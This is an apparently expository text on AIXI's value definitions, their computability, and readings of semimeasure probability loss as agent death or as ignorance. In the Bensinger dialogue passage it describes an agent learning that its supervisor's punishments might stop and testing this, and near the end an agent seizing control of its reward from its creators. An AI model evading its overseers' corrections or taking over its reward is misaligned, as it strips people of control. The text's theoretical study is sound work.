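Taking action 2 later or more than once is worth less than 1.25, so the best plan is to take it at the first step and then play safe. But if the first reward arrives, the agent faces the same problem at the second step, because the relative discounts haven't changed and the value counts only rewards from the present step onwards. The best plan is now to take action 2 at the second step and play safe after that. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore always takes action 2, a policy whose iterative value at the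 start was 0.

The recursive value avoids this because it satisfies the Bellman equation, from which it takes its name. After a history h, a policy that takes action a has the recursive value

W(h) = (1/Γ_t) Σ ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r_t + Γ_(t+1) W(hae)), summing over all percepts e

where hae is the history after the new action and percept. The reward at this step enters the sum with the probability of receiving it, and later events can't take it away. A plan that is best now therefore remains best after each step. In the modified environment, always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 4/3, the highest possible, and the agent has no reason to change its mind.

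Leike and Hutter define an optimal policy as one that attains the highest possible value after every history. They cite a theorem that every environment has an optimal policy, but under the iterative value the modified environment has none. The plan that is best at the first step takes action 1 at the second step, but by then only action 2 is best. We can still define an agent that recalculates after each history and picks the action with the highest iterative value. Leike and Hutter's computability results for the iterative value apply to this agent.

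### When the difference persists

If a computable measure describes the true environment, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. The true environment loses no probability, so the choice of definition eventually has little effect on how AIXI evaluates the policy it is following.

This guarantee does not cover actions that AIXI doesn't take. Suppose one hypothesis is that action 2 gives a reward of 1 and then no more percepts arrive. If the agent has only taken action 1, this hypothesis can fit the data as well as the true one, so the agent has no reason to lower its relative weight. The recursive value includes the reward predicted for action 2, but the iterative value does not. Agents using these two values can therefore still disagree about whether to try action 2, even after a million steps.

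### What an algorithm can approximate

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value because an algorithm can approximate it more easily. They leave aside whether an environment can really end.

At the start of the history, an algorithm can approximate the recursive value of the best policy from below if the discounts are computable. This works because rewards are never negative, so the value over the first m steps can't fall as m grows, and because we can approximate ν from below for each m. Later in the history, we have to divide by the probability of the percepts so far, so the recursive value is then only limit computable, like the next-symbol probabilities of M.

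The iterative sum can fall as m grows, as it does in the perilous environment, so to know its limit we have to know which histories never end. Suppose an environment runs a program on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time the program halts. If the program runs forever on some input, no further percept arrives. If it halts on the first thousand inputs but not on the next, then with the discount 2^(−t) the recursive value is 1 − 2^(−1000) and the iterative value is 0. If it halts on every input, both values are 1. Approximating the iterative value to within 1/3 is therefore enough to decide whether the program halts on every input, which no limit computable function can do for all programs. The recursive value differs by only 2^(−1000) between the two cases, which is too little for an approximation this coarse to distinguish them.

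Leike and Hutter work out how much computing power is enough for each agent. Their results use three kinds of limit computation: ordinary, with a halting oracle, and with a stronger oracle that can also determine whether a program halts on every input.

| Agent | Always picks a best action | Stays within ε of the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true, computable measure | limit computable | computable |
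| AIXI, recursive value | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | limit computable with the stronger oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

With a fixed lifetime m, the iterative agent needs to know only which histories reach step m. A program that prints m percepts does so in finite time, so approximations from below are enough. The iterative value is therefore no harder to approximate than the recursive one, but it still leaves out rewards from histories that end before step m.

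### Why ties matter

The two columns of the table differ because of ties. Suppose our estimates of the values of two actions rise and fall as they converge. If the true values differ, the estimates eventually show which is higher. If the values are equal, the estimates may keep switching order forever, and an agent that follows them then never settles on an action. Either action would be fine, but no algorithm can in general detect the tie. This problem affects even an agent that knows the true environment, and it is unrelated to missing probability.

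An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid the problem by switching actions only when another looks better by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each switch brings a real improvement, so the agent can switch only a limited number of times. The margin can shrink from step to step so that the total loss stays below ε.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a mixture of infinitely many environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, to show how hard it can be to detect ties between actions. The observations first specify a program by its number. Action β then gives a reward of 1 forever in every environment, while action α does so in the ith environment only if the program halts on the ith input. The agent prefers α in a tie, so under the recursive value it chooses α exactly when the program halts on every input. No limit computable policy can do this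 for all programs. The difficulty comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, because an agent that always chose β would also be optimal in this mixture, and its policy would be easy to compute.

### Which results depend on the universal machine

The table states only how much computing power is enough. Leike and Hutter also prove that no algorithm computes AIXI exactly, whichever universal machine we use. If one did, we could build a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment has some positive weight w in ξ. As AIXI acts in it, AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the value it expects from its policy falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But deviating has value at least w, since the environment fits all the data and would then give reward 1 forever. AIXI would therefore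 deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm computes its actions. The argument works for both definitions of value.

The stronger results hold only for specially built machines. Leike and Hutter start from any universal mixture ξ and construct an environment that behaves like ξ until the observations specify a program. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts. If the program never halts, no more percepts arrive after β. They then form a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of 1/8. It is also universal because it still gives every environment in ξ a positive weight.

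The special environment makes the right action better by at least 1/4, and the ξ part can offset this by at most 1/8, so the right action remains better by at least 1/8. Any policy whose value is always within 1/9 of the highest must therefore choose β exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can compute such a policy, although it may be limit computable. The proof also works for the recursive value.

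The proof for the iterative value with an infinite horizon uses a different condition on β. Choosing β gives a reward of 1 at each step while the program halts on successive inputs, and the percepts end at the first input on which it doesn't halt. A policy within 1/9 of the highest iterative value must then choose β exactly when the program halts on every input, so the policy can't be limit computable. This doesn't work for the recursive value, because the recursive value of β is almost as high when the program first fails to halt on a very late input as when it always halts.

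*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI "is not limit computable" only for the iterative value, an infinite horizon and universal machines of this special kind, although its abstract states the result without qualification. A limit computation with a halting oracle is enough to compute exactly optimal recursive AIXI, but the paper doesn't rule out that one without the oracle would also be enough.

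The choice of universal machine can also make the agent's problem trivial. For any fixed lifetime m and two possible actions, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine whose first m random bits determine, at each step, whether it swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the program. The first m percepts then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including those a simple algorithm can compute. This doesn't contradict the general proof that AIXI is incomputable, because that proof lets the lifetime grow while the machine stays fixed.

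For every universal machine, the recursive value allows a limit computable agent with an infinite horizon and arbitrarily small loss, but the iterative value doesn't. This is a good reason to define AIXI with the recursive value, but it doesn't settle what the missing probability means. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter call the use of semimeasures "primarily a technical trick" and say it doesn't matter whether the environment ends or the agent dies. However, the recursive value treats the missing probability as a future with a reward of 0 at every step, so adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter show that when rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the recursive value is also a Choquet integral, which doesn't require assuming that the history ends.

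## Reading the missing probability as the agent's death

The recursive value treats an end to the percepts as a future with a reward of 0 at every step. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that we should regard an agent that receives no more percepts as dead. The conditional loss is then the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. This reading yields theorems about how agents treat danger, but it also makes an agent's attitude to survival depend on where its designer puts the zero of the reward scale.

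### No percept, no further action

An agent's policy chooses each action from the history so far, and after the first step that history has to end in a percept. If the agent acts and the environment returns nothing, the policy has no input to work on, so the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues define this as the agent's death. Its probability after the history h and the action a is the conditional loss of the true environment μ:

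L(h, a) = 1 − Σ μ(e | h, a), summing over all percepts e

If we replace μ with the universal mixture ξ, the same formula gives AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying.

The definition covers any sequence of death probabilities, since each is the loss of some semimeasure. Suppose we want a robot to have a 1% chance of dying at the first step and a 5% chance at the second. We can take any environment that loses no probability and multiply its percept probabilities by 0.99 at the first step and 0.95 at the second. Infinitely many environments with these losses can be built this way. The risks can also depend on the agent's actions, which lets us describe avoidable dangers. If an algorithm can compute both the risks and the percept probabilities, the environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses.

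### Death as a state with reward 0

One can also model death as a state that the agent never leaves, in which it receives the same percept at every step. No probability is missing in this model, because the environment always returns a percept. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises recursive value, provided the percept in the death state has reward 0.

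To convert an environment μ into one with a death state, μ′, we add a death percept d with reward 0. At each step, d gets the probability that μ loses and the ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, so the total is now one. Once d has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability one. The death percept is the end marker from the construction of a measure on finite and infinite sequences, with a reward attached.

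The recursive value is a sum with one term for each percept sequence, proportional to the sequence's probability times its last discounted reward. A sequence without d has the same probability and the same final reward in μ′ as in μ, so it contributes the same term. A sequence that contains d must also end in d, so its final reward and its term are both 0. The remaining terms sum to the recursive value of the policy in μ. The same argument applies at any later time while the agent is alive. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent chooses the same actions in both.

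The proof depends on the recursive value. In the perilous environment, each use of action 2 carries a 1/2 chance that no percept ever arrives again. Always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2/3 and an iterative value of 0. If we add a death state, the environment becomes a probability measure, so the two definitions agree and both give 2/3. Adding the death state therefore changes this policy's iterative value but not its recursive value.

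Martin and colleagues regard the agreement between the models as a sign that they capture something general about death. But the proof uses only two properties of the death state, that it is permanent and that its reward is always 0. A robot locked forever in an empty room with a reward of 0 at every step is in a state with the same properties, so a recursive agent would be indifferent between the room and death. The theorem establishes how the agent values an end to its percepts, but not whether death is what ends them.

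### Adding a constant to every reward

Under a probability measure, adding a constant c to every reward adds c to the value of every policy, so the agent's choices stay the same. If probability can go missing, the agent collects the extra c only at the steps it lives to see. The recursive value W of a policy π then becomes

W(π) + c · S(π)

where S(π) is the expected discounted survival:

S(π) = (1/Γ₁) · Σ γ_t · (probability that the percept at step t arrives)

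If the environment loses no probability, S is 1 for every policy. Otherwise S can differ between policies, and the constant acts as a bonus or a penalty for staying alive. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still doesn't change how policies rank, because it multiplies every value by the same number.

In the perilous environment, action 1 pays 1 and is safe, action 2 pays 2 if the agent survives, and the discount at step t is 2^(−t). An agent that always takes action 1 has S = 1, so its value becomes 1 + c. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the percept at step t with probability 2^(−t), so

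S = Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

and its value becomes 2/3 + c/3, or (2 + c)/3. The two values are equal when c = −1/2. Below that, the agent prefers the risky policy.

| Constant added (c) | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 and 12 | 11 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
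| −0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

The reward for action 2 is exactly 1 higher than for action 1 in every row. The preference has already changed at c = −0.6, where both rewards are still positive, so an agent can start risking death before its rewards become negative. Raising c makes the agent extremely cautious, because differences in survival come to outweigh all other differences between policies, while lowering c makes it increasingly prefer policies that end its life soon.

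This happens because the reward for being dead stays at 0 while all the other rewards move. Adding c to a living agent's rewards affects its choices in the same way as leaving those rewards unchanged and giving a dead agent a reward of −c per step. With c = −1/2, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 1/2 at every step on the original scale. Martin and colleagues point out that death is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0, although nobody has programmed a value for death into the agent.

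A designer can avoid this by specifying a reward for death. Martin and colleagues mention that one can add an explicit death state and choose its reward. Wyeth and Hutter allow a more general agent, whose utility function assigns a value to every finite and infinite history. If we shift the reward for death along with the others, the two policies in the perilous environment are worth 1 + c and 2/3 + c, so their order never changes. The designer then has to decide how bad death is, which the recursive value fixes by default.

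### Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows the true environment. They assume that after every history at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise all the agent's actions would have the same value. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0, because the probability of every later reward is 0.

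If rewards are bounded and never negative, any action whose value isn't 0 has a positive value, so the agent prefers it to certain death, which has value 0. If all rewards are negative, every action that might be followed by a percept has a negative value, so the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent chooses certain death when all its other options have negative values.

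These theorems cover only deaths that are certain and immediate. An agent with positive rewards may still take enormous risks. If action 2 in the perilous environment gave a reward of 30 instead of 2, always taking it would be worth 10, compared with 1 for the safe policy. The agent would then take it at every step, even though it had only one chance in 1,024 of surviving the first ten. Negative rewards don't always make an agent seek danger either. If action 1 gives a reward of −1 and action 2 gives −10 whenever the agent survives, always taking action 1 is worth −1 and always taking action 2 is worth −3.33. The agent chooses action 1 because the chance of dying doesn't make up for the larger penalty.

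Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use the reward range to make an agent destroy itself before it became dangerously capable, though they warn that such an agent would pose risks of its own.

### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying, and all of that experience comes from times when it survived. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it never loses probability, whatever the agent does, and risky otherwise. In a safe, computable environment, the bound on M's total loss carries over to AIXI, so its estimated chance of dying goes to zero along the path it takes. Martin and colleagues show that the estimate goes to zero in a risky environment too.

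Every risky environment μ has a safe twin, which we get by applying Solomonoff normalisation after each action. If the conditional loss of μ at some step is L, each percept's probability under μ is 1 − L times its probability under the twin. By Bayes' rule, observing any percept then multiplies the odds of μ against its twin by 1 − L. These odds never rise, and they fall each time the agent survives a step where L is positive.

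Suppose μ gives the agent a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, and the agent starts with equal belief in μ and its twin. After 50 steps, the odds on μ are

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

so the agent is about 99.5% confident that it was never in danger. Greater risk produces this confidence sooner. If the chance of surviving each step is only 0.5, the odds fall below 0.005 after eight steps. Unequal starting beliefs only delay the process. If the description of the twin is ten bits longer, μ starts as the favourite by 1,024 to 1, and with a survival chance of 0.9 the twin overtakes it after 66 steps.

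This reasoning is sound, though it looks perverse. If 1,000 agents start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about five of the first group and all of the second will be alive after 50 steps. A survivor who doesn't know which group it belongs to should be about 99.5% confident that it is in the safe one. The five survivors in the risky environment are mistaken, but they can't find out, because only their own death would count in favour of μ. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe the evidence.

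They also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin for any sequence of actions. Solomonoff's theorem bounds the expected sum of the squared differences between ξ's predictions and the twin's when the twin generates the percepts. No history is more probable under μ than under its twin, so the same bound holds under μ, and the differences go to zero with μ-probability one. The twin assigns no probability to death, so AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying also goes to zero. If μ is only lower semicomputable, the proof can fail, because normalising μ may produce an environment outside AIXI's hypothesis class, just as normalised M lies outside the class that M dominates.

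This limit has little meaning for an agent with a constant 10% risk of death at each step. Such an agent eventually dies with probability one, so the theorem describes only the probability-zero case in which it lives forever. The limit is more meaningful when the risk shrinks fast enough that the agent has a positive probability of living forever. The calculation of the odds, by contrast, holds at every step the agent reaches.

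### The cliff

AIXI can become sure that it will go on living without becoming sure that nothing can kill it. In Martin and colleagues' example, an agent stands near a cliff. One action is always safe and always produces the same percept. The other is to jump, which means certain death. An agent that never jumps observes nothing that distinguishes the risky environment from its safe twin, since both predict the same percepts for the safe action. The odds therefore stay where they started, even after a million steps. (What the twin predicts after a jump is a matter of convention. All the percept probabilities there are 0, so there is nothing to rescale.)

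We can see both kinds of learning in the perilous environment if the agent is unsure whether action 2 is dangerous. Let p be its probability that action 2 carries the 1/2 risk of death, and 1 − p its probability that action 2 is safe and always pays 2. Always taking action 2 is then worth

p · 2/3 + (1 − p) · 2

which exceeds 1, the value of always taking action 1, exactly when p is below 3/4.

A small difference in initial belief can make one agent permanently cautious and another increasingly reckless. An agent that starts with p = 0.8 never tries action 2, so it learns nothing about the danger and its p stays at 0.8. An agent that starts with p = 0.7 takes action 2 at once. Each time it survives, the odds that the action is dangerous halve, and after ten successes p is about 0.002. If the danger is real, only one such agent in 1,024 survives ten attempts.

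*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and an imaginary defender called Xia. It considers whether a supervisor could teach the agent about fatal actions in advance, by punishing it a little more the closer it gets to one. The critic objects that the agent would learn what its supervisor punishes rather than what kills it. It might notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, suspect that they would stop if the person left, and test this at the next opportunity.

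### Does the loss follow danger?

Wyeth and Hutter call the death reading the "mainstream" view, but know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. One reason for doubt is that much of the loss depends on how easy it is to describe a stopping point. Whatever has happened to the agent, AIXI's conditional loss after n percepts, like M's after n symbols, is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n.

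If a robot sits in a quiet room for a very long time, the death reading implies that the lower bound on its estimated chance of dying jumps after 2^20 percepts, because 2^20 has a short description. The jump occurs even though nothing in the room has changed and the robot is in no more danger than before. It is unlikely to matter much in practice, since the total loss along the path is finite in any safe, computable environment.

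A defender of this reading can reply that real dangers often have short descriptions too. A program that already simulates the room needs only a short addition to "stop when something crushes the robot's processor", and that event happens only once. Some of the missing probability should therefore fall where the robot is in danger, while the rest falls at stopping points that are easy to describe for other reasons.

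Bensinger's critic doubts that AIXI would ever expect its percepts to end. Xia suggests adding a special symbol for death and removing every hypothesis in which anything else follows it, an idea much like the later death state. The critic replies that a program that prints the percepts so far and then the death symbol forever is longer than some program that prints the same percepts and continues as before. An agent that had seen only ordinary percepts would therefore expect more of them, even with an anvil falling towards it.

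In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Cole Wyeth responds that AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs loop without printing anything more, and that such a program can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. For example, a program might simulate the world and find each percept by searching the simulation for the robot's camera. Once the anvil has crushed the camera, the search never finishes. The program would need extra instructions to print anything further, so in this case the hypothesis that the percepts end is the shorter one. Whether stopping takes extra bits depends on how a program produces its percepts, so there is no general rule that supports the critic.

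### Dying without an end to the percepts

An agent might also expect its percepts to continue after its body is destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", which acts on its environment from outside and whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. People often compare it to someone playing a video game, who goes on watching after the character dies. AIXI could expect to see a black image forever after the anvil lands, or to keep seeing the room while its actions no longer have any effect. These hypotheses lose no probability, so the conditional loss leaves out part of what we would ordinarily call the agent's expectation of death.

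Seeing another agent die wouldn't correct this. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue points out that if an AIXI watches its identical twin being destroyed, its own percepts continue, and the twin's destruction is just another observation.

The equivalence theorem provides a partial reply. If the agent expects a black image with a reward of 0 at every step, it assigns this future the same value as an end to its percepts, and it avoids the anvil just as carefully. The reply fails if the agent expects any reward after its destruction, or if we add c to every reward, because the black image then gives a reward of c at every step, while an end to the percepts still has a value of 0.

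Hutter argues that the problem won't matter in practice, according to Wyeth's summary in another comment. An agent with a camera can watch itself act, much as people see their own hand when they write, and it will learn a model of its hardware this way, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Such an agent could learn that damage to its arm reduces its rewards, and might well generalise to worse damage. This makes sensible behaviour around anvils more likely, but it doesn't make the missing probability a measure of the danger, since the agent could learn all of this from hypotheses that never stop.

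### Programs that have nothing more to predict

The most direct challenge to the death reading is that it depends on taking a hypothesis literally. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter distinguish two ways to understand a hypothesis that loses probability. If we take it as a literal account of how the world produces percepts, the loss is the chance that the world stops producing them. We can also treat it as a defective predictor. The mixture is then a practical way to combine many predictors, none of which has to be true, and the loss means that some of them have nothing more to contribute.

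A program that stops after a certain number of percepts may be making no prediction about what follows, rather than predicting that nothing will, just as a weather forecast that runs only to Friday doesn't imply that the world will end then. M also loses probability when we use it to predict a series of coin tosses, where there is no agent to die and we may be quite sure that the tosses will continue.

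Martin and colleagues' strongest reply is that their definition is general enough to represent every pattern of risks as the loss of some semimeasure. Someone with independent reasons to believe that an environment kills agents at a certain rate can express that belief exactly as a semimeasure, and then use the theorems to work out how an agent will behave. But a semimeasure can also lose probability for reasons unrelated to risk. AIXI's conditional loss combines contributions from programs that simulate the agent's destruction, programs that stop at round numbers and programs stuck in an endless search, and we can't tell from the total how much comes from each.

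A recursive agent responds to this total whatever its source. If its rewards are positive, it has a reason to avoid actions after which many of its hypotheses get stuck, even if those actions are harmless. If its rewards are negative, it has a reason to take those actions.

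## Reading the missing probability as ignorance

If a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions, its probability still belongs to the infinite sequences that begin with what it printed, but the prior doesn't determine how to divide it among them. Wyeth and Hutter propose leaving it undivided and treating a semimeasure as a set of probability measures, one for each way to divide it. An agent can then compare policies by their lowest expected value over the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this lowest value equals the recursive value. With other rewards, using it instead of the recursive value can reverse the agent's choice.

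### The core of a semimeasure

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. The set is closed if it includes the limits of sequences of its members, and convex if it includes weighted averages of its members. For example, someone who knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 can represent this by the set of all distributions that give heads a probability in that range.

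The credal set that Wyeth and Hutter assign to a semimeasure ν is its core:

Core(ν) = all probability measures p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

Here p is a measure on infinite sequences. To find ν(A), we use the measure P from the extension theorem, which covers both finite and infinite sequences, and add up the probability of the infinite sequences in A and of the finite strings whose continuations are all in A. If a program prints 01 and stops, its probability counts towards the event "the sequence begins with 0", because every continuation of 01 begins with 0. It doesn't count towards "the third symbol is 1", because only some continuations have a 1 there.

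A measure p is in the core exactly when p(x) is at least ν(x) for every string x, because the inequality for strings implies the inequality for all events. Any event that depends on finitely many symbols splits into the largest cylinder sets inside it. The values of p and ν on the event are the sums of their values on these cylinder sets, so adding the inequalities for the strings gives the inequality for the event. The inequality for all other events follows by approximation.

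In the mixture of three programs, every measure in the core gives at least 1/3 each to the sequences of A (all 1s) and B (010101…), and divides the 1/3 of C, which stops after 11, among the sequences that begin with 11. All these measures therefore give a first symbol of 1 a probability of 2/3, but the probability of another 1 after 11 ranges from 1/2 to 1. Solomonoff normalisation makes it 1, which the core permits. The normalised measure mixture lies outside the core because it discards C from the start and gives a first symbol of 1 a probability of only 1/2.

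Every measure in the core of M keeps M's dominance, so Solomonoff's guarantee applies to it. So if the data come from a computable measure, the ignorance about the next symbol disappears in the long run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* uses "capacity" for a bounded function on events that never decreases when an event grows. According to the supplement, sets of probability functions can, to some extent, take the place of such non-additive functions. For a semimeasure, the core is such a set.

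### An expectation without additivity

Suppose only one symbol is still to come. A semimeasure assigns probability 0.5 to 0 and 0.3 to 1, so 0.2 is missing. A bet pays 10 if the symbol is 0 and 4 if it is 1. Under the measures in the core, the probability p of a 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, so the expected payoff, 4 + 6p, ranges from 7 to 8.2.

The Choquet integral gives the lower end of this range directly. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

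∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, integrating over b from 0 to infinity

where ν(f ≥ b) is the value ν gives to the event that the payoff is at least b. For a probability measure, this is a standard formula for the ordinary expectation. In the example, the payoff is at least 4 whatever happens, so the values of b up to 4 contribute 4 · 1. Only a 0 pays more than 4, so the values of b from 4 to 10 contribute 6 · 0.5. The total is 7.

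When payoffs can be negative, the definition also subtracts the integral of 1 − ν(f ≥ b) over negative b. If we lower both payoffs by 6, to 4 and −2, the result also falls by 6, to 4 · 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 1.

For every b, each measure in the core gives the event "the payoff is at least b" at least as much probability as ν does, so no expectation over the core can be lower than the Choquet integral. Assigning all the missing probability to the lowest payoff, here 4, gives a measure whose expectation equals the integral. This assignment adds to the probability of a payoff of at least b only when every outcome pays at least b, so the measure gives all these events as little probability as possible at once.

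For longer sequences, we assign the loss at each string x to the continuation of x with the lowest payoff. Let g(x) be that payoff, or the greatest lower bound on the payoffs if no continuation attains it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation under P, in which each infinite sequence has its own payoff and each finite string x has the payoff g(x). They note that this equality also follows from more general results that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995.

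If we multiplied each payoff by its probability and added the results, the bet would be worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 = 6.2. This is lower than the expected payoff under any measure in the core, because the sum gives the missing 0.2 a payoff of 0, although the bet always pays at least 4.

### When this gives the recursive value

For an agent, an outcome is an infinite history of actions and percepts, and its payoff is the discounted sum of rewards. The function g(h) is then the return that the agent is guaranteed after the history h, whatever follows. This guarantee can only rise as the history grows, because fewer continuations remain possible. The Choquet integral is the guarantee at the start plus the expected total of its later increases:

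∮ f dν = g(ε) + Σ ν(h′) · (g(h′) − g(h)), summing over all histories h′ of at least one step

Here h is h′ without its last action and percept, and ν gives the probabilities of histories under the agent's policy.

If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation pays 0 at every step. The guarantee is then the discounted reward received so far. It starts at 0 and rises by γ_t r_t when the reward r_t arrives, so the formula becomes

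Σ ν(h′) · γ_t r_t

which is the recursive value, apart from the constant factor 1/Γ₁. Wyeth and Hutter say that the two agree "almost coincidentally". The death state with reward 0 leads to the same number because it, too, adds nothing to the rewards already received.

If all rewards are negative or 0, a reward of 0 at every step is the best continuation, so the recursive value is the highest expectation over the core. The same formula makes an agent pessimistic about missing probability when rewards range from 0 to 1 and optimistic about it when they range from −1 to 0. On the ignorance reading, this optimism explains why agents with negative rewards seek actions that lose probability.

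### The perilous environment again

In the perilous environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the percepts with probability 1/2 each time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The discount at step t is 2^(−t). The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation of any history gives a reward of 1 at every step.

If the agent always takes action 2, the rewards it receives before the percepts end are worth 2/3, as in the recursive value. The percepts end at step t with probability 2^(−t), and a reward of 1 at every step from then on is worth 2^(−t) + 2^(−t−1) + … = 2^(1−t). The missing probability therefore adds

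Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(1−t) = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the policy is worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, because it loses no probability. The recursive agent prefers the safe policy, but the Choquet agent prefers action 2. It is guaranteed at least 1 per step in any case, and action 2 offers a chance of more.

The core allows any continuation of a history that stops, including a reward of 1 after action 2. The environment itself never gives this reward, but it makes no prediction once its percepts have ended.

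Suppose we add 0 to the list of possible rewards and leave the environment unchanged. No action gives a reward of 0, but the worst continuation now gives 0 forever. The value of always taking action 2 falls to 2/3, and the agent returns to the safe policy. In general, if m is the lowest reward on the list, always taking action 2 has value (2 + 2m)/3, which exceeds 1 when m is above 1/2. The agent's choice can therefore depend on a reward that it has never seen and that none of its hypotheses predicts.

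On the other hand, the Choquet value doesn't depend on where we put the zero of the reward scale. If we add c to every reward, including every reward on the list, each infinite history is worth c more, because the discounts sum to 1. The expectation under each measure in the core therefore rises by c, and so does the lowest expectation. With rewards of 1 + c and 2 + c, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 + c and always taking action 1 is worth 1 + c, so their order doesn't depend on c. The recursive value of always taking action 2 rises by only c/3. A designer who uses the Choquet value has to decide which rewards are possible, but not how bad death is.

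### Utilities other than reward

The discounted sum of rewards can be treated as a payoff on whole histories, and we can replace it with any other suitable payoff. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of a utility function u on histories, so the percepts need not contain rewards. Their definition covers earlier proposals such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising observations. One motive is AI alignment, since an agent that maximises an external reward might seize control of the reward from its creators.

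Not every utility function has an optimal policy. In an example from the paper, an agent that first takes action 1 at step t receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. There are no other rewards and no discounting. Waiting until step 10 gives 0.9 and waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. It is always better to wait one step longer, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which means that along every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities still possible must both converge to the utility of that history. The example violates this condition because the agent can still get almost 1 however long it has waited, but waiting forever has utility 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the rewards after step n can change it only by an amount that goes to zero as n grows. If we multiply the payoff in the example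 by 0.9^t, the best time to act is step 4, when the discounted payoff is about 0.49.

To see why continuity is enough, we take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act in the first step, so infinitely many of the policies act alike in that step. Infinitely many of those also act alike in the second step, and so on. These shared actions define a limiting policy, and for any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree with it that far. By continuity, sufficiently late steps hardly affect the utility, so the limiting policy has the highest value. Continuity fails in the example without discounting, where the limiting policy waits forever and has value 0 instead of 1.

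In their most general definition, Wyeth and Hutter assign utilities to finite histories as well and take the expectation under P. This suits the death reading, since a designer can choose the utility of dying after each history. The Choquet integral doesn't allow this choice, because it gives each finite history the utility of its worst continuation. For example, an agent that prefers dying early over every possible continuation doesn't maximise a Choquet integral.

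### Approximating the value from below

The Choquet value is easier to approximate than an expectation that assigns arbitrary utilities to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable at the start of the history if the environment is lower semicomputable and the utility function u is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. The same is true of the value of the best policy.

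The core helps explain the theorem. At any stage, an algorithm has only lower bounds on the environment's probabilities. We can make these bounds form a semimeasure, whose core contains every measure that the algorithm hasn't yet ruled out. As the bounds rise, fewer measures satisfy them, so the core shrinks and the lowest expectation over it can only rise. To approximate the value of the best policy, the algorithm works on many policies in parallel and keeps the highest lower bound it has found.

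This can fail when finite histories have other utilities. For example, an environment might run some program and return percepts only if the program halts. If the utility is 1 when no percept ever arrives and 0 otherwise, the value is 1 if the program runs forever and 0 if it halts. An algorithm that approximated this value from below could confirm that a program never halts, which no algorithm can do for all such programs. The value equals the missing probability, so its estimate falls as the estimates of the other probabilities rise. Under the Choquet integral, a history without percepts would have utility 0, the utility of its worst continuation, so the problem wouldn't arise.

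The recursive value has the same problem when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter point out that if we reverse the signs of non-negative rewards that include 0, the value becomes approximable from above but typically not from below.

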